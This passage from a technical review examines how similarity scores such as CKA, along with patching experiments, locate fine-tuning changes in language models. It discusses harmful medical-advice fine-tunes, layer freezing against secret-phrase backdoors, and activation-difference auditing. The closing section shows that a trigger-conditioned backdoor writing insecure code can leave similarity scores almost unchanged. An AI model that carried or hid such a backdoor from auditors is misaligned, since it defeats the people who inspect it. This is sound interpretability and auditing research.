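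| Model | Objective | Slope, standard | Slope, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| GPT-2 medium | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| CodeGen-350M | Next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
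| Pythia-1.4B | Next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope persisted in BERT for every objective tested, and in GPT-2 for every objective except SimCSE. In Pythia-160m, it fell to zero for next-token prediction.

Billa connects this with how the layers are built. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP runs after attention, on a stream that includes attention's output. In Pythia and CodeGen, the two run in parallel on the same input. Among the smaller models, sequential designs kept positive slopes in 10 of 12 cases, while parallel designs did so in 2 of 8, or 3 of 8 counting a Pythia slope of 0.018. Among the larger models, the parallel design has the higher slope (0.265 for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 0.099 for OPT-1.3B), so block design alone can't explain the pattern.

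The equal-step control makes every layer's steps the same length, but a layer whose steps keep pointing the same way still moves further than one whose steps cancel. The control also changed some models much more than standard training did. At 40 per cent depth in Pythia-160m, the Procrustes distance for next-token prediction was 0.956 with the control and 0.088 with standard training. Billa reports that early layers in models such as GPT-2 normally receive almost no gradient from contrastive objectives. Equal-step enlarges the small updates that result, which are mostly noise, and this probably explains why several slopes disappeared.

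More importantly, even when every layer gets the same relative update, layer 20's output still reflects the changes in layers 1 to 19. A slope that remains in the equal-step models could equally come from this accumulation or from structure intrinsic to the model, though Billa treats it as evidence of intrinsic structure. Running the layer swap on these models would help separate the two explanations.

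### The last measured point

Billa does not say whether the point at 100 per cent depth comes before or after the model's final normalisation. GPT-2 has this step after its last block, and the Hugging Face library's GPT-2 code applies it before returning the last activation. Billa loaded his models through this library, so if he used the standard list of activations, his last point probably comes after the normalisation too.

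The scores for GPT-2 trained on next-token prediction fit this reading. One minus CKA jumped from 0.001 at 90 per cent depth to 0.596 at 100 per cent. A real change in the last layers could cause this jump, but so could normalisation, by reducing the influence of a few very large coordinates that had dominated the earlier scores. BERT normalises the stream inside every layer, so its last point should be comparable with the others.

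Fitting the line again to only the first six of Billa's published values shows how much depends on the last one. These are the equal-step slopes for BERT on hidden words and for the other models on next-token prediction:

| Model | All seven points | First six points |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| OPT-125m | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.16 | 0.22 |
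| Pythia-160m | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Pythia's slope no longer vanishes, and the gap between sequential and parallel designs largely disappears for this objective. A straight line fits Pythia poorly in either case, because its change peaks at 40 per cent depth and then declines. With standard training on the same objectives, all the slopes remain positive without the last point, although GPT-2's falls from 0.51 to 0.09. The evidence therefore seems stronger for a general rise towards the output than for the conclusions about which architectures keep that rise.

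### How much of the change is in the final layer?

Billa also summed one minus CKA over the seven depths and calculated the last depth's share of the total. If the change were equal at every depth, that share would be 14 per cent.

| Model | Type | Share at the last point |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 37% |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 41% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 57% |
| Pythia-160m | Decoder, parallel | 47% |
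| CodeGen-350M | Decoder, parallel | 56% |
| RWKV | Recurrent | 57% |
| Mamba | State-space | 69% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder, sequential | 98% |
| OPT-125m | Decoder, sequential | 100% |

The shares vary widely by architecture, but they don't measure how much of the change each layer caused, since the change at every point includes change carried over from earlier layers. One minus CKA also exaggerates how concentrated the change is, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change. With Procrustes distance, the last point's share for next-token prediction under standard training is 62 per cent in GPT-2 and 56 per cent in OPT. The doubt about normalisation applies to these figures too.

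The steepness of the slope depended partly on the objective. Before any further training, Billa compared each new objective's gradient at the last layer with the original objective's. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper when the two gradients were less similar. BERT's slope was steepest for next-sentence prediction because its existing output layer labelled 88 per cent of sentence pairs as consecutive when only half were, and correcting this bias changed the representations mainly near the output.

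Billa trained every model on the same Wikipedia text and included no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kinds of training that chatbot auditors most often care about. He also used fewer inputs (290) than there are coordinates per activation (at least 768), which probably makes the Procrustes distances too small.

### Is there new computation in the late layers?

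If new computation had to be in the layers where activations change most, LoRA adapters should train better in those layers than in randomly chosen ones. Billa tested this with equal numbers of trainable parameters. In Mamba, adapters in the most-changed layers did better than randomly placed ones in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins. In BERT trained to predict masked words, they did worse, with a final loss of 2.44 compared with 2.31 for random placement. Spreading the same number of parameters across all layers worked best in most cases.

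Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests the late layers more directly, by swapping a whole block of them. He cuts a 32-layer model at layer 19 and runs all four combinations of base or fine-tuned early layers with base or fine-tuned late layers. At the first token where the two original models disagree, he measures how far the fine-tuned model's choice leads the base model's choice in logits. Replacing the base late layers with the fine-tuned ones raises this lead by $\Delta_B$ after the base model's early layers and by $\Delta_D$ after the fine-tuned model's. The difference,

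$$\mathcal{C} = \Delta_D - \Delta_B ,$$

shows how much more the new late layers achieve when they receive the activations they were trained with.

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late change works without the earlier ones. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed its own. The late layers of instruction-tuned models depended more on the earlier changes. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the new late layers added an average of 0.76 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after their own, so about a third of their effect remained without the earlier changes.

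These measurements come from hybrid models at selected tokens, and the public models differ in many ways besides their type of training. Zhou therefore also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair received an ordinary instruction naming the format, and the other had to learn a made-up code for it. Learning the code raised $\mathcal{C}$ by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and $\mathcal{C}$ increased for all three random seeds in both. Zhou suggests that the earlier layers must first learn to interpret an unfamiliar code before the late layers can produce the right format. Examining only the late layers of such a model would miss part of the mechanism.

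## Is the layer that changed most the one that produces the new behaviour?

Nobody has yet shown that the layer that changed most produces the new behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues (2026) overwrote a fine-tuned model's activations at the layer with the lowest similarity, and much of the lost behaviour came back. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that the layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important components for a task. These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because neither experiment tests whether a dip in similarity marks where the new behaviour begins.

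### Patching at the lowest point

In their main experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model with 24 layers, to give bad medical advice. Of their 150 prompts, 93 described urgent situations. According to a keyword search, the base model recommended urgent care for 29.0 per cent of these and the fine-tuned model for 10.8 per cent. CKA between the two models stayed high in the early layers and fell in the last three, with its lowest value at layer 22, the third from the top. Paraphrasing the prompts or changing the training seed barely altered this pattern.

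They then ran the fine-tuned model on the prompts again, replacing its layer-22 activation with the base model's at each step of generation. The urgent-care rate rose from 10.8 to 22.6 per cent, recovering nearly two thirds of the drop from fine-tuning. The gain of 11.8 points is only 11 more prompts out of 93, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 20.4 points. A language model graded the answers for safety from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned model scored 1.97, the patched model 3.73 and the base model 3.57.

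The reverse patch also worked. Putting the fine-tuned model's layer-22 activations into the base model lowered its urgent-care rate from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent, the full original shift. Patching the fine-tuned model at layer 3 did not restore the rate at all. In three fine-tuned models trained with different seeds, the layer-22 patch restored the rate to between 22.6 and 23.7 per cent.

Ciaperoni and colleagues correctly conclude that layer 22 is causally involved in the shift, since changing the activations there changes the advice. But changing the activations at most other late layers would probably change it too.

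### What a late patch replaces

The residual stream after layer 22 contains everything the first 22 layers added to it, including any differences that began in much earlier layers. Replacing it with the base model's version at every token position therefore gives the same result as running the base model's first 22 layers followed by the fine-tuned model's last two. The patch removes the effects of training on all 22 layers at once.

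Read this way, the published rates describe five models, three of them hybrids:

| Layers taken from the base model | Urgent-care rate |
|---|---|
| None (the fine-tuned model) | 10.8% |
| 1–3 | 7.5% |
| 1–22 | 22.6% |
| 23–24 | 10.8% |
| All 24 (the base model) | 29.0% |

Restoring layers 1 to 3 did not help, but restoring layers 1 to 22 helped a lot, so the important changes are probably somewhere in layers 4 to 22, which are 19 of the model's 24 layers. Narrowing this down would require patches at the layers in between, but Ciaperoni and colleagues report none at neighbouring layers. If a patch at layer 21 had raised the rate by 11 points, layer 22 itself would account for less than one point of the 11.8-point gain. If that patch had achieved nothing, the important changes would probably be in layer 22. The layer-3 control can't distinguish these cases because it restores only layers 1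 to 3.

The last two layers are harder to interpret. Restoring only those two recovered nothing, which suggests that their changes don't matter. But when they were the only fine-tuned layers left, the rate was about 6 points below the base model's. That gap comes from six prompts, so it may be noise, or it may reflect the kind of dependence between early and late layers that Zhou measured. In his five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned late layers made the instruction-tuned model's preferred token the top prediction in 51.3 per cent of cases when they followed their own earlier layers, but in only 22.3 per cent when they followed the base model's. He recommends that anyone who traces an effect of fine-tuning to the late layers test them with both sets of earlier layers.

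### The placebo model

Ciaperoni and colleagues also patched their placebo model, which they had trained in the same way on correct medical advice. Its urgent-care rate fell from 36.6 to 28.0 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. They treat this as evidence that the layer-22 effect is specific to the harmful training, but a patch that made any model behave more like the base model would give the same pattern. The base model's rate is 29.0 per cent, so such a patch should raise the harmful model's rate from 10.8 per cent and lower the placebo's from 36.6 per cent, and both rates moved in those directions.

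Two other uses of the placebo model would be more informative. The first is to compute its CKA profile, which Ciaperoni and colleagues do not report. If its similarity is also lowest at layer 22, the dip probably comes from training on medical text in general. The second is to patch its activations into the harmful model. The two models were trained with the same settings, so the patch would mainly replace whatever differs because of the quality of the advice.

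### Three larger models

The same study repeats the analysis on three larger models, where choosing a layer was harder. Linear CKA was lowest at the last layer in all three, but Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that patching there is uninformative because it trivially reproduces the base model's output. Patching at the third-to-last layer has a milder form of the same problem, since the fine-tuned model has only two layers left in which to do anything different.

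They turned to the rescaled version, whitened CKA, but patched the layer with the lowest whitened score in only one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, where it was layer 13 of 32. In Qwen3-4B the score was lowest at layer 15 of 36, but patching there produced several degenerate answers, so they used layer 13, which had the next-lowest score. In Qwen2.5-14B the score was still lowest at the last layer, so they used the third-to-last layer, as in the small model.

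All three patches made the answers more like the base model's and raised the safety grade nearly to the base model's level. Counting the one in the small model, four patches have now worked, at depths from just over a third of the way up to almost the top. We would expect this if patching almost any layer beyond the early ones works.

The Llama result is the most informative of the four. A patch at layer 13 leaves 19 fine-tuned layers in place, yet the answers were graded almost as safe as the base model's. Most of the unsafe advice therefore seems to depend on changes in the first 13 layers. The whitened profile led to a useful layer to patch here, although nobody knows whether patching at layer 10 would have worked as well.

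A hybrid can also fail because its two halves don't fit together, as the degenerate answers from Qwen3-4B illustrate. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unimportant.

A layer can also be useful for describing a change that began in another layer. In the small model, layer 22 may help in this way even if training introduced the change at layer 10. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer-22 activations of both versions of the model. After fine-tuning, features for acute injuries and for confusion became weaker, and a feature for diet and long-term risk reduction became stronger. These changes fit advice that plays down emergencies, although a feature for poisoning and traumatic injury also became stronger.

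### Important components in other layers

Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They trained each model on six datasets, two for judging the sentiment of reviews, two for answering questions about a passage, and two for translating English into French. For every model and task, CKA between the base and fine-tuned models was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers. These profiles looked much like those of Ciaperoni and colleagues, but the two studies compared their profiles with different things.

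Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find the components behind each task. For every input $x$ they made a corrupted version $x'$ with the key information masked. In the review "a sometimes tedious film", for example, they masked "tedious". The score for the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\; a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big\rangle\Big| ,$$

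where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's logit lead for the correct answer over the best wrong one. The second term is the change in $v$'s input when only $u$ receives the corrupted text, and the gradient estimates how much that change affects the lead. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer.

They checked these estimates by actual patching. Corrupting the 400 connections lowered performance by 79 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and task, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random ones. The chosen connections clearly matter more than average, though random damage on this scale is also severe.

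Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than change was. Li and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when a quantity is spread evenly over all layers and 0 when it is all in one layer. The entropy was 0.40 to 0.74 for the EAP scores and higher for the changes in attention patterns. The layers with the highest EAP scores were often not those where attention had changed most.

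From this they conclude that the size of an internal change is "only weakly correlated" with causal importance, but they give no coefficient for that relationship. The correlations they report concern other questions. One, of 0.71 to 0.72, shows that the ranking of connections stays similar when a different word replaces the masked ones. Others relate the overlap between two tasks' components to the loss of performance on one task after training on the other. The layer-by-layer plots show EAP scores alongside changes in attention, while the CKA curves appear separately in an appendix. They therefore give little quantitative support for the claim as it applies to CKA.

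### What performs the task and what training changed

Li and colleagues ran EAP on the fine-tuned models, so it found the components that do the task after training, including those that already did it before. Fine-tuning improved Llama-2-7B's score on CoQA, one of the question-answering datasets, by only 5.95 per cent, so most of the components behind that score probably did the same job in the base model. GPT-2 Small's score on SQuAD, the other question-answering dataset, rose by 535 per cent, so fine-tuning may have added much more there. If change and importance coincide only where training added something, they should match more closely for GPT-2 on SQuAD than for Llama on CoQA. Li and colleagues don't split their results this way, but they cite earlier work by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for keeping track of entities in a text.

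The two measures would probably peak in different layers anyway. An EAP score measures how much one component's output matters, while CKA on the residual stream compares the sum of everything up to a given layer. Even if training had changed only the highest-scoring components, similarity could keep falling in later layers, all the way to the output. The mismatch is therefore good evidence against using a late dip to locate the components that perform a task, but weak evidence about where fine-tuning introduced a behaviour.

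In another experiment, Li and colleagues found some evidence that training does alter important components in ways that affect performance. They froze the components that two tasks had in common and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations they report, performance on the second task fell less than under ordinary fine-tuning, with scores 2 to 84 per cent higher. But they did not try freezing an equal number of other components, which might also have protected the second task.

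EAP could address the question about training more directly if the comparison were between models. In place of the corrupted input, an analyst would use the base model's activations on the same text:

$$S^{\text{diff}}_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\; a^{\text{ft}}_v(x) - a^{\text{base}}_v(x)\big\rangle\Big| ,$$

again counting only the part of the difference that reaches $v$ from $u$. A component that does the same thing in both models would then score zero, however important it is for the task. A component with unchanged weights could still score highly, because it may receive a changed input and pass the difference on.

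### Moving weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by copying the weights of one component, such as an attention head or a single MLP neuron, from the fine-tuned model into the base model and running the same input. If the component only passes on differences from earlier components, copying its weights has little effect, because the earlier components in the base model haven't changed.

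Their test case is instruction following. They first find a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without one. $F$ measures how closely the activation at a chosen layer points along that direction. The score of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied in}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right] .$$

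A model has too many neurons to test one by one, so Sun and colleagues use gradients to estimate the same quantity for neurons.

They describe a hierarchy in which components in shallow layers are the likely sources of the signal, attention heads in middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. If this is right, the late layers of an instruction-tuned model can differ greatly from the base model's while carrying out a change that began in much earlier layers.

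Part of this result follows from the method, because weights above the chosen layer cannot affect that layer's activation and so cannot score. Copying one component at a time also misses changes that work only in combination, which Zhou's results suggest are common in instruction-tuned models.

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) took fine-tuned versions of five chat models, reset a few neighbouring layers at a time to their values before fine-tuning, and measured the loss on test data. A higher loss meant that the fine-tuned model relied more on what those layers had learned. The ranking of layers was fairly stable across five training datasets, with an average rank correlation between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model. Which layers matter for fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the model as well as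 the training data.

Liu and colleagues then compared these losses with the CKA similarity between each layer and its neighbours in the model before fine-tuning. The two measures were strongly related, and restoring layers did the most harm where neighbouring layers were least alike. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the rank correlation was between −0.84 and −0.88. In that model, neighbouring layers differed most in about layers 8 to 14 of 32, and very little above layer 15. So the fine-tuned model relied most on changes in its lower middle layers, well below the late layers where similarity dips in most published base-to-fine-tuned profiles.

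This is the best evidence so far against treating the late dip as the source of the new behaviour, but it is indirect. Liu and colleagues didn't compute a similarity profile between the base and fine-tuned models, so we can only assume that theirs would show a late dip. Restoring a layer can also raise the loss because the restored layer no longer fits its neighbours, and this effect is probably larger for layers that transform their input strongly. The relationship nearly disappeared for the raw Llama 2 7B model, where correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15.

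### Training only the layers that CKA selects

If CKA could identify the layers where new behaviour forms, training only those layers should work better than training others. Two studies tried something similar, but both used CKA to compare layers within a single model before fine-tuning. They therefore test whether CKA can predict which layers are good to train. Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model, layer by layer, might work better or worse.

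Ogawa and colleagues used CKA to measure how much each layer's output differed from its input on the task data, then applied LoRA to the half of the layers with the largest differences. They compared this method with five fixed choices of layers, using RoBERTa on a set of language-understanding tasks. Training the layers chosen by CKA gave an average score 2.5 points higher than training the first six layers, 1.5 higher than training layers at both ends and 1.3 higher than training the last six, but only 0.4 higher than training alternate layers and 0.2 higher than training the middle six.

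They then compared training the layers chosen by CKA with training the middle layers in three larger generative models, using two kinds of LoRA and four tests of mathematics and programming. The CKA choice did better in 13 of the 24 comparisons. Its average advantage was about half a point, and roughly two thirds of that came from a single programming result, where Mistral-7B scored 48.2 instead of 40.6. Always training the middle layers would have worked nearly as well in most cases.

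Liu and colleagues trained only the five layers of Llama 2 7B Chat that were least similar to their neighbours. Over the first few dozen steps the loss fell faster than when they trained the five most similar layers, and it came close to training the whole model. They also tried freezing layers as a defence against backdoors. In this kind of attack, someone fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests succeed when they contain a secret phrase. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully harmful:

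| Model | Nothing frozen | Five most similar layers frozen | Five least similar layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the least similar layers gave the most protection in every model, but freezing the most similar layers gave about half to three quarters as much, so some of the protection probably comes from training fewer layers, regardless of which ones. Depth is another possible explanation. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the least similar layers are mostly in the lower middle and the most similar ones are near the top, so the test is close to comparing middle layers with late ones.

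Neither study compared the layers it selected with randomly chosen ones. Billa's adapter experiments included random placement, with mixed results. Together, these experiments give little reason to think that choosing layers by CKA works much better than a sensible default.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The direct test is to patch between the two models at every layer, in both directions, and compare the effects with the similarity profile. Researchers have already built the parts. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes how to exchange activations between a base model and a preference-tuned one, one layer at a time. For each prompt $x$ it uses a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ and measures

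$$\Delta\log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x) .$$

Because the answers are fixed, the patched model doesn't have to generate any text. The score is also continuous, so small effects are easier to detect than with a yes-or-no count over 93 prompts.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports such a sweep on OLMo 2, an open model, exchanging activations between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions at 12 layers between 2 and 32. On the study's measure, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Exchanging activations at all token positions at layer 6 brought the base model to −0.48, so nearly the whole difference was in place by that layer. From layer 12 onwards, exchanging only the positions after the text had the same effect. Exchanging only the positions of the text did almost nothing at any layer. An analyst who had patched only a late layer would probably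 have found a strong effect but missed how early the difference arises.

The sweep also shows why patching in both directions is necessary, since a hybrid can behave in a way that neither original model does. In another comparison in the same study, patching lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model's own score was only −0.04.

Comparing such a sweep with a similarity profile takes some care. Let $R_\ell$ be the share of the behavioural difference that disappears when layers 1 to $\ell$ come from the base model. It starts at 0 with no layers replaced and ends at 1 with all of them replaced. One minus CKA usually rises with depth as well. The two curves would therefore correlate strongly even if a dip had nothing to do with where the behaviour begins. The comparison should use the steps,

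$$c_\ell = R_\ell - R_{\ell-1} ,$$

which give the extra effect of restoring layer $\ell$ once the layers below it are restored. For the small medical model, $R_3$ is about −0.2 and $R_{22}$ about 0.6. Layer 22 would count as a source only if $c_{22}$ made up a good part of that rise. The steps can change with the order in which layers are restored, so it would help to restore the weights of each layer separately as well, much as Liu and colleagues did with small groups.

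The experiment needs several fine-tuned versions of the same base model, including a control, because a single pair of models provides only a few dozen layers and neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B would be a good place to start. In a separate test by Ciaperoni and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning cut its urgent-care rate from 46.2 to 2.2 per cent, more than twice the shift in the small model. With 150 prompts, two fixed answers each, 32 layers and both directions, the sweep takes 19,200 patched forward passes. At 200 tokens per text, that is about 4 million tokens, far fewer than a crosscoder needs.

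## What can the similarity score miss or exaggerate?

A fine-tuned model can answer far more questions correctly than its base model while every layer scores above 0.999. A layer can also score close to 0 even though the model's answers have hardly changed. Many of these misleading scores occur because linear CKA ignores any shift that all inputs share and gives the largest activations much more weight than the rest. Others come from the choice of probe inputs, and using a different similarity measure does not help with those.

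### Better answers from nearly identical activations

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained several open models further on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, a stage called mid-training, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised average scores on six benchmarks by about 8 to 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 8B and Mistral 7B. It moved the weights 580 times less than mid-training had in Granite, and 370 times less in Nemotron-H, a model that combines attention with Mamba layers.

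They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, and CKA stayed above 0.998 at every layer. They did this for Granite, Llama and Nemotron-H, so the headline results come from partly different models. For those three, the study also gives the share of correct answers on 200 competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct before reinforcement learning | Correct after | Lowest CKA of any layer, mathematics prompts |
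|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 75.5% | 79.5% | 0.9997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 64.6% | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 61.6% | 83.0% | 0.9993 |

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs for the same input, their activations must differ at some layer, unless a change in the output layer accounts for the whole difference. Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes small adjustments within the arrangement that mid-training created. That may be right, but their profiles could also have missed something, because they ran only the prompts through the models and averaged over tokens. The models produced the correct answers in responses with a median length of about 1,200 to 1,800 tokens, and the profiles include none of those tokens.

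Two details of the method may also have raised the scores. The paper's formula doesn't mention centring, and standard CKA is biased towards 1 when there are few inputs (here 200). Neither is likely to explain the whole result, because the same method gave scores as low as 0.41 for Nemotron-H before and after mid-training.

Small changes can also add up over a long answer. Suppose every token has the same independent chance of a mistake that ruins the answer. For answers of about 1,100 tokens, Llama's score would rise from 43.1 to 64.6 per cent if that chance fell from about 0.08 to 0.04 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows how a tiny change at each token could have a large effect on the final score.

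In Runwal and colleagues' study, the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. Reinforcement learning moved the weights of the original models about as far as those of the mid-trained models, but the gains were much smaller. In Nemotron-H, mid-training lowered CKA to 0.41 at layer 48, while the share of correct answers fell by 5 points. Reinforcement learning left CKA at 0.9993 or higher and raised the share by 21 points. Mid-training did change the model's behaviour in another way, making the median answer four times as long.

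### A shift shared by every input

One kind of change is completely invisible to CKA. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $b$ to the activation of every input, so that

$$Y = X + \mathbf{1}b^{\top}.$$

Multiplying the centring matrix $H$ by a column of ones gives

$$H\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}) = \mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1} = 0,$$

so $HY = HX + H\mathbf{1}b^{\top} = HX$. The centred tables of inner products are therefore equal:

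$$\tilde L = (HY)(HY)^{\top} = (HX)(HX)^{\top} = \tilde K .$$

The cosine between a table and itself is 1, so $\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=1$ however long $b$ is. If fine-tuning also makes other changes, the score reflects only those. The corrected estimator misses $b$ too.

The similarity score can also put a dip at the wrong layer. If training adds a constant vector at layer 10, CKA at layer 10 is still 1. The next layers normalise the stream and pass it through non-linear functions, so by layer 12 the shift may affect some texts more than others. CKA would then start to fall at layer 12, two layers after the models first differ.

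### What a shared shift can reveal

Shifts of this kind can reveal a lot about the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give harmful advice or play a word-guessing game.

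The Activation Difference Lens runs 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both the base and fine-tuned models. It subtracts the base activation from the fine-tuned one at the middle layer, then averages these differences separately at each of the first five token positions. Because the averages are hard to interpret as lists of numbers, the method inserts each one into a prompt that asks a model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Steering the fine-tuned model with these averages also produced text resembling the training data.

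To measure how useful this information is, they gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what the model had been trained to do. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Fine-tuned models with a grade of at least 2 | With a grade of at least 4 |
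|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The shift also affects the models' predictions. In three fine-tuned models, Minder and colleagues replaced each activation's component along the average difference with the base model's component. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but two became better at predicting unrelated text. This suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting, in which the model reduces its loss by always expecting the subject that every training document shares.

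They did not measure CKA, so it is an inference that a similarity profile would miss these shifts. The proof guarantees only that CKA removes the average difference, and each text may also have a difference of its own. An analyst can find out how much is shared from activations that are already saved. With $\delta_i = y_i - x_i$ for each input and $\bar\delta$ for their average, the shared fraction is

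$$s = \frac{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}.$$

$s$ is 1 if every input moved by the same vector and close to 0 if the movements cancel out. Independent movements in random directions give about $1/n$, or 0.002 with 500 inputs. If $s$ is close to 1 and the shift is large, a CKA of 0.999 is not evidence that the layer stayed the same.

How much of a shift CKA removes also depends on token position. The lens computes a separate average at each position, and CKA removes that average completely if every row of the matrix comes from the same position. If the rows come from different positions, the shift varies between them and part of it still affects the score.

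This blind spot probably matters most for narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Mixing general web text into the narrow fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2.

### One large coordinate

A change can also have almost no effect on the score if something much larger stays the same. In the earlier four-input example, fine-tuning tripled the first coordinate and CKA was 0.78. If both versions also have a third coordinate, equal to 100 for the first input and 0 for the other three, the same tripling gives a CKA of about 0.999999.

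After centring, the sum of squares of the third coordinate is 7,500 in both models. For the first coordinate, it is 2 in the base model and 18 in the fine-tuned model. CKA's numerator here multiplies the two models' sums for each coordinate, so the third coordinate contributes more than 56 million and the first contributes 36. Procrustes distance is affected less, but it also falls, from 0.46 to 0.02.

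Real language models have the same problem to some degree, as seen in the last layers of the three larger medical-advice models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the effect of dominant directions rather than single coordinates. They deleted principal components from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and checked when each measure's score changed detectably.

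The threshold for each measure was the distance it gave between two BERT models pre-trained with different random seeds. CKA crossed its threshold only after 97 per cent of the components had been deleted. By then, a linear classifier's accuracy at reading sentiment from the activations had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85 per cent of the components deleted and accuracy at 70 per cent. These thresholds are high for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the two normally differ much less than separately trained models do. An analyst looking for small dips in similarity would notice the deletion earlier, but the result still shows how little the smaller components affect the scores.

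Rescaling the coordinates, as whitened CKA does, is the obvious remedy, but the details matter:

| Treatment of the four inputs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates only | 0.78 |
| Third coordinate added | 0.999999 |
| Third coordinate added, each model rescaled by its own variances | 1 |
| Third coordinate added, both models rescaled by the base model's variances | 0.87 |

Rescaling every coordinate to a variance of 1 in each model separately undoes the tripling, so the score becomes exactly 1. In a real model, the change will rarely line up with single coordinates this neatly, so this rescaling would hide only part of it. Dividing both models' coordinates by the base model's standard deviations shrinks the large coordinate and keeps the change. The analyst can also leave out the few largest coordinates, which restores the score to 0.78 here, and compare them between the two models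 in a separate step.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase and otherwise behave as before. If the training doesn't change the model's activations on other prompts, every similarity measure will show no change at any layer when the probe set lacks the phrase.

Including the phrase in a few prompts may not be enough. Let $q$ be the share of probe inputs that contain it. Assume that the phrase makes the fine-tuned model add one vector of length $c$ to those inputs' activations, in a direction in which the base activations do not vary. Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared distance of the base activations from their average, and let $p_{\text{eff}}$ be their effective number of dimensions. With many inputs, and if the inputs with the phrase are otherwise typical,

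$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}, \qquad t = q(1-q)\,\sqrt{p_{\text{eff}}}\;\frac{c^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For $c=\sigma$ and 50 effective dimensions, the scores are:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.84 |
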